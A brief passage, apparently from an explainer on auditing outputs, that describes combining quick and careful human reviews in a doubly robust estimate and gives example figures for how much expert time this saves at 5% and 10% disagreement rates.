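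The careful reviews can also correct the quick ones, with the quick verdict replacing the cheap judge in the doubly robust formula. Whether this saves time depends on how often the two reviews disagree. If they disagree on 5% of outputs, and the careful verdict is right, it is best to carefully review about two in nine of the quickly judged outputs. This achieves the same accuracy as careful reviews alone with about 28% less expert time. If they disagree on 10%, the saving falls to about 4%, and the company might as well give every audited output a careful review.
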